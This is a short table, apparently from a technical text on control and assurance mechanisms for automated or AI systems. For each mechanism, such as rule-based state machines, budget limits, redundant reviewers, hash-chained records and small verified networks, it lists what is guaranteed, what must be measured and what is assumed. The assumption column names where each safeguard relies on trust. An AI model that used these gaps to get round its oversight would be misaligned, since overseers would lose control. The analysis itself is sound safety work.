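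| State machines and written rules | No guarded call happens out of order | How often the rules block legitimate work | The facts that the rules use are true |
| Commitment limits | Total charges never exceed the budget | Whether past losses match the charges | Future losses won't exceed the charges |
| Redundancy | How many approvals are enough for a given number of faulty reviewers | How often reviewers make the same mistake | Reviewers won't share more mistakes in use than in tests |
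| Hash-chained records | Earlier entries haven't changed since someone outside took a copy | How well investigators can find the cause of a failure | The gateway recorded every event truthfully |
| Small learned networks | The output stays within limits for every input in a region | Performance outside that region | The inputs describe the real situation |
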